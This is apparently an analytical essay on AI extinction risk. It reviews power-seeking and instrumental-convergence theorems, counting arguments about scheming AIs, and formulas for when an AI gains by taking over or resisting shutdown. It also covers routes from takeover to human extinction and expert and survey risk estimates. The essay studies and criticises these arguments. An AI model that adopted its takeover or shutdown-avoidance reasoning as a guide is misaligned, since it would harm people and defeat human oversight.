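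Marklund and colleagues admit that their theorem may not describe AI as companies now deploy it. Developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which no longer explicitly optimises anything, though it might still behave as if it did. The paper leaves open when a frozen system is safe and whether continually updating the goal would prevent catastrophe.

Many of the results also describe what happens as optimisation becomes unlimited, but a real superintelligence would have limits. Cross and colleagues describe an optimiser that makes each state more likely by a factor of e^(k × score), where k is its power. In the railway example, an optimiser with no power picks among the four states at random, and the average value to people is 0.5. At k = 10 it crashes the trains 70 percent of the time and the average is 0.26. At k = 50 it crashes them more than 99 percent of the time.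 The theorem describes only what happens as k grows without bound. A superintelligence might be close enough to that case for the difference not to matter, but we can't tell from the theorems, because nobody knows how to measure a real AI's k.

None of these models has a variable for human survival. They measure harm as lost utility, so a lasting collapse of the electricity supply could count as a catastrophe under Marklund and colleagues' definition even if most people survived it. A proponent of inevitable extinction still has to show either that the AI's goal leaves out human survival and competes with it for resources, or that the goal is so badly wrong that it is effectively random. Almost no random arrangement of the world contains people, but a goal is unlikely to be random if its designers tried to make it resemble their own.

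## Theorems on whether most goals lead to power-seeking

Predicting a disaster without knowing a superintelligence's goal depends on instrumental convergence. Since 2015, researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence in which most goals favour seeking power or resources. Their theorems prove a tendency, mainly towards keeping options open, but most rely on a way of counting goals that may have little to do with how people train machines.

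### What instrumental convergence claims

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have basic drives to survive, keep their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless something counteracted those drives. Bostrom's 2012 instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining such things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. By 2014 he was using this idea to suggest that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence, since even an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited resources.

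Power can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to seek it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. People have told him that such pursuits would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about the AI's desires. That seems right about drawbacks, but the chance of failure also depends on ability, and a superintelligence would presumably fail less often than a human.

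Bostrom's two parts also leave open how far an agent would go. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, observes that most people pursue money, few rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. He says the argument needs the stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

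*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that a means can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. A robot that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, but if it also wants its owner to be able to switch it off, it may have a stronger reason to let itself be switched off.

### A choice between one ending and three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to establish the tendency to seek power without assuming that machines have human-like ambitions. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ determines how much future rewards count, so a reward *t* steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

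Suppose the agent has to go through one of two doors and can't come back. The left door leads to one end state, where the agent will stay forever. The right door leads to a room from which it can reach any of three end states. Only end states carry rewards, which are 9, 6, 3 and 1 in some order.

There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the four end states. In 18 of them the 9 is behind the right door, so going right is optimal in three cases out of four. The fraction is the same if each reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, because each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

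Turner and colleagues prove their general result by swapping rewards. In each of the six assignments that favour the left door, swapping the left end state's reward with that of the same end state on the right moves the 9 to the right. Every assignment that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, and 12 more assignments favour right without a partner. The same method works in any environment where the future beyond one action contains a copy of the future beyond another, provided the agent can't reach either future any other way. In these environments, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the other.

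This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't cover all reward functions and that it depends on symmetry. In the example the majority was three to one, but the general theorem guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favour the larger side as favour the smaller one.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

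POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the first factor turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the position behind the left door has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room behind the right door has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

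Now suppose that going left means being switched off, and that there are 1,000 end states on the right instead of three. Going left is then optimal for only one in 1,001 random reward functions. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive can lead to thousands of others. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid dying immediately, even though few of those functions resemble the game's actual score.

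### From keeping options to taking control

An AI that prefers not to be switched off may not want to control anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why this happens. Thorstad objects that a theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them (premise 6), but doesn't show that the AI would try, since an AI that wanted to save the whales would also achieve more by staying on.

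Keeping options open can even favour caution. Turner and colleagues note that their result suggests optimal agents will tend not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. People are also hard to replace. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might likewise close off options, by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. This may give little protection, because an AI could keep that option open by preserving a small number of people, and it might gain many more options by taking everything else.

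In 2015 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved an older theorem that deals with resources directly. They modelled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them and adds up the utility it gets from each. As Thorstad describes the result, the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to drain a region if it can gain more by using the resources elsewhere. If the drained region is the Earth, this is closer to accidental extinction than anything in Turner's theorem. But it resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about goals that leave something out, and Thorstad regards it as a claim more about trade-offs between values than about instrumental convergence. The theorem also assumes the agent's indifference.

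Whether one agent's gain in power reduces another's depends on what they want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing the others' power. He thinks one agent's gain is at least partly another's loss when agents want different things and won't give way, as would probably be the case with a misaligned AI.

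### What randomly chosen goals would favour

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He asks whether rationality alone would make it more likely to choose some actions than others. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so he asks how probable each choice is. He counts an action as convergent if an agent with *n* actions available has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it.

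He finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's desires, and towards having more choices later. The first can be quite small. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. If it values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is the best option 29 percent of the time, and each certain outcome 35 percent. Such a bias could make an AI want to remove unpredictable humans, but it could also deter the AI from attempting a risky takeover.

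Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Other critics dispute particular items on Bostrom's list. Bales and colleagues report Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow's model supports Bostrom on that point.

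A commenter objected to Gallow that most random desires would make control over the future very valuable, so agents would gain power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident what random desires would favour in such a case. He added that it matters whether the agent commits to a complete plan at the start or decides anew at each step.

Tarsney's results are more favourable to instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, any agent that isn't completely indifferent will almost certainly choose the first. Survival usually offers a wider range than death, since a surviving agent can generally do nothing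 and get what it would have got by dying.

These results differ from Gallow's because they concern different choices. Tarsney compares situations where having more power involves no sacrifice, while Gallow allows decisions where gaining power means giving something up. Tarsney accepts that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about its goals.

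His proof compares the abilities of two agents. One can rule out any single outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The other can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utilities when there are ten outcomes.

| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
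| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Which of two abilities gives more power can differ between agents. This uncertainty largely disappears when one option is absolute power, because no expected-utility maximiser can do better than being able to bring about any outcome it likes. Tarsney thinks near-absolute power would tempt most such agents unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking it were very large. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many competing powers, where no agent can expect to gain that much power.

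Tarsney therefore rejects less of the thesis than Gallow does, especially as it applies to the single dominant machine that proponents have in mind. He also notes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough reason to worry. But he does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals.

### Whether every goal deserves an equal vote

The count of goals depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad's 2026 paper replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 end states and is behind the left door in the example above, random rewards favour going left 97 percent of the time, up from 25 percent with the single shutdown state.

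If that result is a good guide to behaviour, designers could make an AI safe by giving it a Dreamland to retire to. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike, then the original three-to-one majority wasn't a good guide either. A defender could reply that most goals distinguish more between states of the outside world than between ways of counting sheep in Dreamland. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals are likely, and shuffling the rewards doesn't establish it.

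Thorstad's second objection is that shuffling an agent's goals doesn't show which goals it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more swaps that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to be a criminal. He thinks a superintelligence with a serious but imperfect education in human values would be similar.

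The comparison is less reassuring for a machine, because its education might teach it what people value without making it care about those things. But it does show that we can't infer the probability of getting a bad goal from the number of bad goals. Turner and colleagues concede that we have prior information about a machine's goals, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that this may be hard. Bales and colleagues expect future goals to reflect human intentions, technological limits and training. They criticise Gallow too, because his negative results also assume random desires.

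Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised counting arguments more generally in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were replying to the argument that training will probably produce schemers, AIs that only pretend to share their designers' goals, because so many different goals would lead an AI to pretend. They pointed out that a similar argument would imply that machine learning doesn't work. Suppose a network learns the answers to ten yes-or-no questions and then faces ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways to answer the new questions, and only one gets all ten right. If every way were equally likely, the network would answer all ten correctly about 0.1 percent of the time. Real networks often do far better, because training favours some patterns over others.

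Evan Hubinger and others replied that this refutes only a crude way of counting. Training selects among settings of a network's internal numbers, and a simple rule may correspond to many more settings than a complicated one. Giving simple rules more weight implies that networks will often generalise well, but it might also give more weight to simple, bad goals. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* uses something like this count, since it calls a strategy convergent if the strategy serves most "compactly describable goals", such as making paperclips or keeping a single button pressed.

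This reply does not settle the question. "Make paperclips" is shorter than a description of everything people value, which supports the pessimists. But a network trained on human writing represents a great deal of what people value, so a goal that refers to that knowledge might be simple for the network even if it would take volumes to write down. Nobody has shown which kind of goal training is more likely to produce in a superintelligence, and the theorems don't cover this.

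In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in the mathematics. As *The Veto Variable* explains, they consider only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argue that an agent that learns such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training completely. However, *The Veto Variable* notes that the argument is still about a set of possible goals and involves no experiment. If training favours some compatible goals over others, counting the compatible ones can mislead just as counting all goals can.

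The failure of these counting arguments is not evidence of safety. People might also give an AI power-seeking goals on purpose, as Bales and colleagues mention, which would explain its behaviour without instrumental convergence.

### Bounded, short-term and cheap goals

Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational for this AI because doing so would only delay the milk.

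More generally, let *s* be the AI's chance of achieving its goal if it leaves people in charge, and s′ its chance after a successful takeover. If a failed takeover means that it fails at its goal too, and a takeover has no other cost, the attempt is worthwhile only if:

chance that the takeover succeeds > s ÷ s′

The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Goal | Chance of success without a takeover | Chance after a takeover | Takeover must succeed more than |
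|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a quart of milk | 99% | 99.9% | 99.1% of the time |
| Keep a button pressed for 1,000 years | 20% | 95% | 21% of the time |
| Turn a galaxy into paperclips | 0.01% | 50% | 0.02% of the time |

A modest goal can still be dangerous. Pressing a button takes very little energy, but keeping it pressed for a thousand years means dealing with everyone who might want to release it. To give little reason to seek control, a goal probably has to require few resources and be quick to finish.

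An upper limit on utility is not enough to prevent power-seeking, since all of Tarsney's results already use utilities between 0 and 1. How close the agent can get to the maximum without much power matters more. With Turner and colleagues' uniform rewards, going from 100 available end states to 1,000 raises the average best reward only from 0.990 to 0.999, and a 1 percent risk of ending up with nothing would outweigh that gain. If only one of the 1,000 end states is worth anything, the same increase raises the agent's chance of reaching it from 10 percent to 100 percent.

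A short time horizon also weakens the tendency. If γ is 0, Turner's agent considers only the next state's reward, and with identically distributed rewards it is equally likely to go left or right however many end states lie beyond. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for less extreme cases. His agent earns a reward *r* at each step, and people switch it off with probability *p* per step. It can instead pay a cost C, lose one step's reward and take control permanently. Taking control is better for the agent if:

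−C + γr ÷ (1 − γ) > r ÷ (1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50r and control is worth 99r minus the reward lost in taking over. The agent should take over if that loss is less than about 49 steps of reward. With γ = 0.5, cooperation is worth 1.98r and control at most r, so the agent should never take over, even if it would lose no reward by doing so.

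Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will choose confrontation by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. This follows only for some values of the variables. At γ = 0.99, if people switch the agent off with a probability of only 0.01 percent per step, even a takeover whose only downside is losing one step's reward leaves the agent worse off, because the extra safety is worth less than that reward. The model also assumes that takeovers always succeed. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, then at the original 1 percent risk, even an attempt with no other downside would need a better than 51 percent chance of success. On the other hand, the model leaves out the resources the agent might gain from a takeover, since it earns the same *r* afterward as before.

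A superintelligence might be able to meet any of these thresholds. Suppose its takeovers succeeded 99.99 percent of the time. Taking over would then improve the chance of delivery for an AI that only wanted to deliver milk, but by less than one percentage point. If it also valued leaving people in charge at 1 percent of the value of the milk, it would leave them in charge. The AI that wants a galaxy of paperclips would do so only if it valued leaving people in charge about half as much as the galaxy.

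## Whether pursuing an unrelated goal would kill everyone

An AI that takes control of the world might still leave people alive, so premise 5, the claim that its method is lethal, needs its own support. The researchers who have argued about this most closely largely accept that a superintelligence would kill people if it cared nothing for them and had no other reason to protect them. They disagree about how likely it is to lack any such reason, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources that even a weak reason might be enough.

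### Routes from takeover to extinction

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans could burn living things for energy to get its work done slightly faster. He recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or the Sun's total output over about 0.0004 seconds. Soares thinks the AI would still harvest the biosphere, even though it would add comparatively little, because the AI doesn't have to choose between it and the Sun. It will harvest both if each yields more energy than it takes to collect.

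The AI could also enclose the Sun in solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would freeze Earth even if the AI had no interest in anything on it. Finally, people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might compete with the first. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier for the AI than watching them all or protecting everything it builds from a rival.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Soares, called it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck Earth's climate. Waste heat alone could do it. Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, while human industry adds about 20 trillion watts. If industry added a fraction *x* of the absorbed sunlight and nothing else changed, the average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin (15°C), would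 become:

T = 288 × (1 + x)^(1/4)

| Industrial heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Compared with industry today | Warming | Time to get there if industry doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 0.7°C | 6 years |
| 10% | 600 times | 7°C | 9 years |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 54°C | 13 years |

Seven degrees of warming would be a disaster, but many people would survive it. If industry kept doubling, warming would rise from there to fifty-four degrees in less than four years, enough to kill almost everyone outside a cooled shelter. An AI might move its factories into space before then, since its own machines would also have to get rid of their heat.

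The test for an accident is again what survivors would mean for the AI's plan.

| Route | How people die | What survivors would mean for the AI's plan | Accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat and pollution | Earth becomes too hot or too toxic | Nothing | Yes |
| Enclosing the Sun | Earth freezes | Nothing | Yes |
| Harvesting the biosphere | People starve or become fuel | A little unused fuel | Yes, in the looser sense of people who are in the way |
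| Preventing a rival superintelligence | The AI kills them | The threat remains | No |
| Winning the takeover | The AI kills them, for example with a pandemic | Possible resistance | No |

Enclosing the Sun comes closest to killing everyone without the AI targeting anyone, though people living underground with nuclear reactors might survive for years. The case for accidental extinction rests mainly on the first three routes. Soares thinks these are enough on their own if the AI is indifferent to humans and can use more resources.

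### What happened to other species

Humans have repeatedly wiped out species without trying to. The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and ate nearly all of the native forest birds. Nobody shipping the cargo meant to harm the birds. The Guam rail survived because biologists caught the last few and bred them in captivity.

But most species have survived so far. Since 1500, humans have driven between 1 and 2 percent of known bird and mammal species extinct, most of them on islands. Whether this is reassuring depends on why the others survived, and Soares discusses two reasons. Cows survive because they are useful and nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something more useful, though cultured meat might change that. Horses lost most of their economic value to the car, and their numbers fell sharply. Soares says the remaining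 horses are around because some people like them.

Being useful probably wouldn't protect humans for long, because an AI that could take a person apart and build a better worker would have no economic reason to keep the person. It might still keep people alive if it cared about them.

Many other species, such as the bacteria in deep-sea mud, survive without protection because humans can't reach them or have no use for the places where they live. Others, such as rats, do well in the conditions that humans create. A superintelligence would be able to reach more places than humans can, and people would not do well on a planet that its factories had heated by 54 degrees. But eight billion people who live on every continent, store food and build shelters are much harder to kill by accident than a bird species confined to one island.

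Smallpox is a better comparison for the threat route, in which an AI kills people because it considers them dangerous. Health workers eradicated smallpox by deliberately tracking it down case by case, as the AI would have to do with people. Governments still kept samples of the virus in two laboratories for research. An AI might keep a few humans for the same reason, which would prevent extinction, though nearly everyone would still die.

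Humanity's effect on other species is a poor guide to the probability of human extinction. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects historical comparisons as starting points for forecasts but acknowledges that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The record does show that great power combined with indifference can cause unintended extinctions, and that a species can survive because a few people care about it a little.

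### The cost of sparing humanity

Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 million metres and is about d = 150 billion metres from the Sun. The share of the Sun's output that it intercepts is its disc's area divided by the area of a sphere at that distance:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a hole for Earth would give up about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky compares this with asking the businessman Bernard Arnault to hand over $77.18 of his $170 billion. Keeping people alive wouldn't take all the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use 800 billion watts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, although growing food would take much more.

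The AI might want the Sun for its mass rather than its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that a superintelligence could use mass-energy for computing. Leaving the Sun alone would mean giving up a whole star, but the AI could dismantle the Sun and light Earth by other means. Supplying Earth's present sunlight for a billion years would take about three parts in 100 trillion of the energy contained in the Sun's mass. If the AI could extract only as much energy as nuclear fusion does, supplying that light would take a few parts in a trillion of the usable energy.

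Delay is probably the larger drawback for the AI. Christiano guessed in 2023 that keeping Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For an AI that planned to use the universe for ten billion years, a month is about one part in 120 billion of that time.

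| What the AI would spare | Rough cost | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 1 part in 2 billion | The Sun's output |
| The energy that human bodies use | 2 parts in a quadrillion | The Sun's output |
| Earth's environment | Less than 1 part in a billion (Greenblatt) | Everything AIs could eventually reach |
| People's minds, copied onto computers | About 1 part in a trillion (Greenblatt) | Everything AIs could eventually reach |

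The cheapest options leave people with very little. Greenblatt notes that an AI might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter.

### Whether an AI would pay it

Let *c* be the cost of sparing people as a share of everything the AI could otherwise have, and let *w* be the value that it places on their survival, measured on the same scale. The AI spares them if:

w > c

If the AI is completely indifferent, *w* is zero, and it won't spare people however small *c* is. This is Yudkowsky's point about Arnault, who won't spend $77 on something he doesn't want, even though he could easily afford it. Even if Arnault spent all his money on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more things than that to buy, so a low price is no reason to expect him to buy any particular one.

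Yudkowsky is right about indifference, which is all his essay claims. He wrote it to refute people who thought the size of the solar system alone would protect humanity. But if *c* is a billionth, *w* hardly has to differ from zero. Christiano calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and said people would willingly spend much more than that on animals, on gods they doubt exist or on treating fictional characters well. An AI would also have more reason to care about humans than about an arbitrary thing, because humans would have built it and dealt with it. Christiano said he knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would make anyone confident that it wouldn't care about humans at all.

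Soares replied that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. Another participant made a similar point, in effect applying Goodhart's law to any slight concern an AI had for people.

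This reply is strong against a preference for having human-like things around, which the AI could satisfy with something that takes fewer resources than a person or that it likes more. It is weaker against a preference for not killing people who already exist, since the original person would still be dead even if the AI built a copy. One commenter suggested that an AI with messy values learned from human culture might leave people alone because they were there first, even if it would never have created them. Nobody knows whether training produces such preferences, or whether a superintelligence would keep them after reflecting on them.

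People might instead try to survive by trading with a superintelligence. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50 hours to make the same amount. If Freedonia makes extra buns and exchanges them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the law only compares trading with not trading. Freedonia would do better to drive the Sylvanians out and take their land if its own people could produce more there than it gains by trading. A superintelligence could presumably get more out of Earth's sunlight than people could offer for it.

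Christiano and Greenblatt think an AI might spare humans because alien civilisations it later met would reward it for doing so, or because it hoped that powerful beings elsewhere would treat whatever it valued in a similar way. The AI might also be unable to tell whether its victory was real, because a distant civilisation could run simulations in which an AI seems to have defeated its makers, and reward the AI if it treats them kindly. Suppose an AI puts the chance of this at one in a million, and sparing people would take a billionth of its resources. Sparing them is then worthwhile if the reward is worth more than a thousandth of its resources.

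Soares says some of this reasoning about cooperating with beings one can never contact seems like mumbo-jumbo to him whenever he looks at it closely. Another participant thought relying on helpful aliens amounted to giving up. That is a fair criticism of such reliance as a plan, but it doesn't affect whether the AI would find the reasoning persuasive. Soares also doesn't claim high confidence that humanity won't get a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

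All of this assumes that the AI would lose little by waiting. If it valued resources 10 percent less for each year of delay, a month's pause would lose it about 0.9 percent of their total value, nearly nine million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt observes that an AI this impatient would have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

Competition would have a similar effect. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month and divide the universe according to their strength. If one pauses for a month to protect Earth, its share falls from a half to a third. They could agree to pause together, and would if each cared slightly about people and could trust the other, but they might fail to coordinate. Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He considered it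 less likely that a completely indifferent AI would kill people incidentally for their resources. Soares disagreed because he expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any such conflict short.

An AI could be just as dangerous while it is still weak, because an AI that might lose has a stronger reason to kill or threaten people than one that has already won. Such killing would be deliberate, so deaths are least likely to be accidental while sparing people would put the AI at a serious disadvantage, except where rival AIs ruin the planet in their rush to beat each other.

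### What individual researchers estimate

In 2023 Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance that AI systems would take over, with 15 percent for systems that humans build and 7 percent for later systems that AIs build. He gave an 11 percent chance that a takeover would kill most people within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and another 9 percent chance that most people would die in other ways during that period, for example in more destructive wars. By "most" he meant more than half, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction. He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

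Greenblatt estimates what happens if misaligned AIs have already taken over. Commenting on Soares's post in 2023, he gave a 50 percent chance that they would kill more than 99 percent of people, and a two-thirds chance that in this case they would kill everyone. That makes extinction about 33 percent likely after a takeover, though he later edited the comment to say that he now considered it notably less likely. In 2025 he put extinction at around 25 percent and expected about half of all people to die on average. His notes divide the risk of extinction as follows:

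- Industrial expansion causes extinction in 15 percent of takeovers.
- An AI that actively wants people dead, or altered beyond recognition, adds 4 percent.
- Killing people to win or keep power adds about 5 percent.

Only the 15 percent covers accidental extinction. Multiplying it by Christiano's 22 percent chance of takeover gives about a 3 percent chance of accidental extinction. Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt has endorsed that number, and it combines guesses made two years apart, but it shows how much smaller the risk of accidental extinction can be than the risk of takeover. Greenblatt also counts a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain without consent so that they approve of the rewiring, so his extinction figure includes some outcomes in which human bodies live on.

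Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on how likely AIs are to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He puts this at about 85 percent, and he thinks there is also about an 85 percent chance that such a motivation would be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing people. This leaves a 28 percent chance that no such motivation protects them (1 − 0.85 × 0.85). A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the first probability at no more than 10 to 15 percent, reasoning that developers who could instil that much concern for humans would probably have avoided a takeover. Replacing 85 percent with 12.5, the midpoint of that range, raises the chance that people are unprotected to 89 percent.

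Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book have mostly argued about the whole chain of premises. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks the existential risk from AI takeover is high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40 percent. The reviewer agrees and estimates a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Both figures include futures in which people survive but lose power to AI.

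More people have recently given estimates for extinction itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. The same month Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC that 10 percent was "not an unreasonable estimate" of that chance. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

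Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave higher figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Irving's estimate of the chance of human extinction as about 50 percent, with no time limit. Williams reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

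None of these figures separates accidental extinction from deliberate killing. Hinton's examples included engineered viruses and cyberattacks, which an AI could use "if it wanted to" get rid of people.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) presents a 2023 survey by AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 82 percent of those who answered a question about the traits of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. This shows broad support for a modest version of premise 3 (nobody can foresee the methods), but not for premise 5.

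Another question in the same survey asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 responses. For the same study, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly adapted question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

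Researchers who answer a survey about AI's future may be unusual too. In response to critics, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered questions about extinction-like outcomes in two different ways. The median answer was 5 percent for three of the four versions of the question and 10 percent for the other. This shows that the wording didn't matter much, but not what people who ignored the invitation think.

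AI Impacts conducted its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer had doubled to 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

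AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10 percent), and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they predate the events that prompted the individual warnings of September 2026.

The surveys don't show how many researchers expect extinction, because someone who is sure that AI will take over and keep everyone comfortable could give the same answer as someone who is sure that it will kill everyone. If a respondent's 10 percent referred entirely to takeovers by misaligned AI, and Greenblatt's 25 percent were right, that respondent's probability of extinction would be 2.5 percent.

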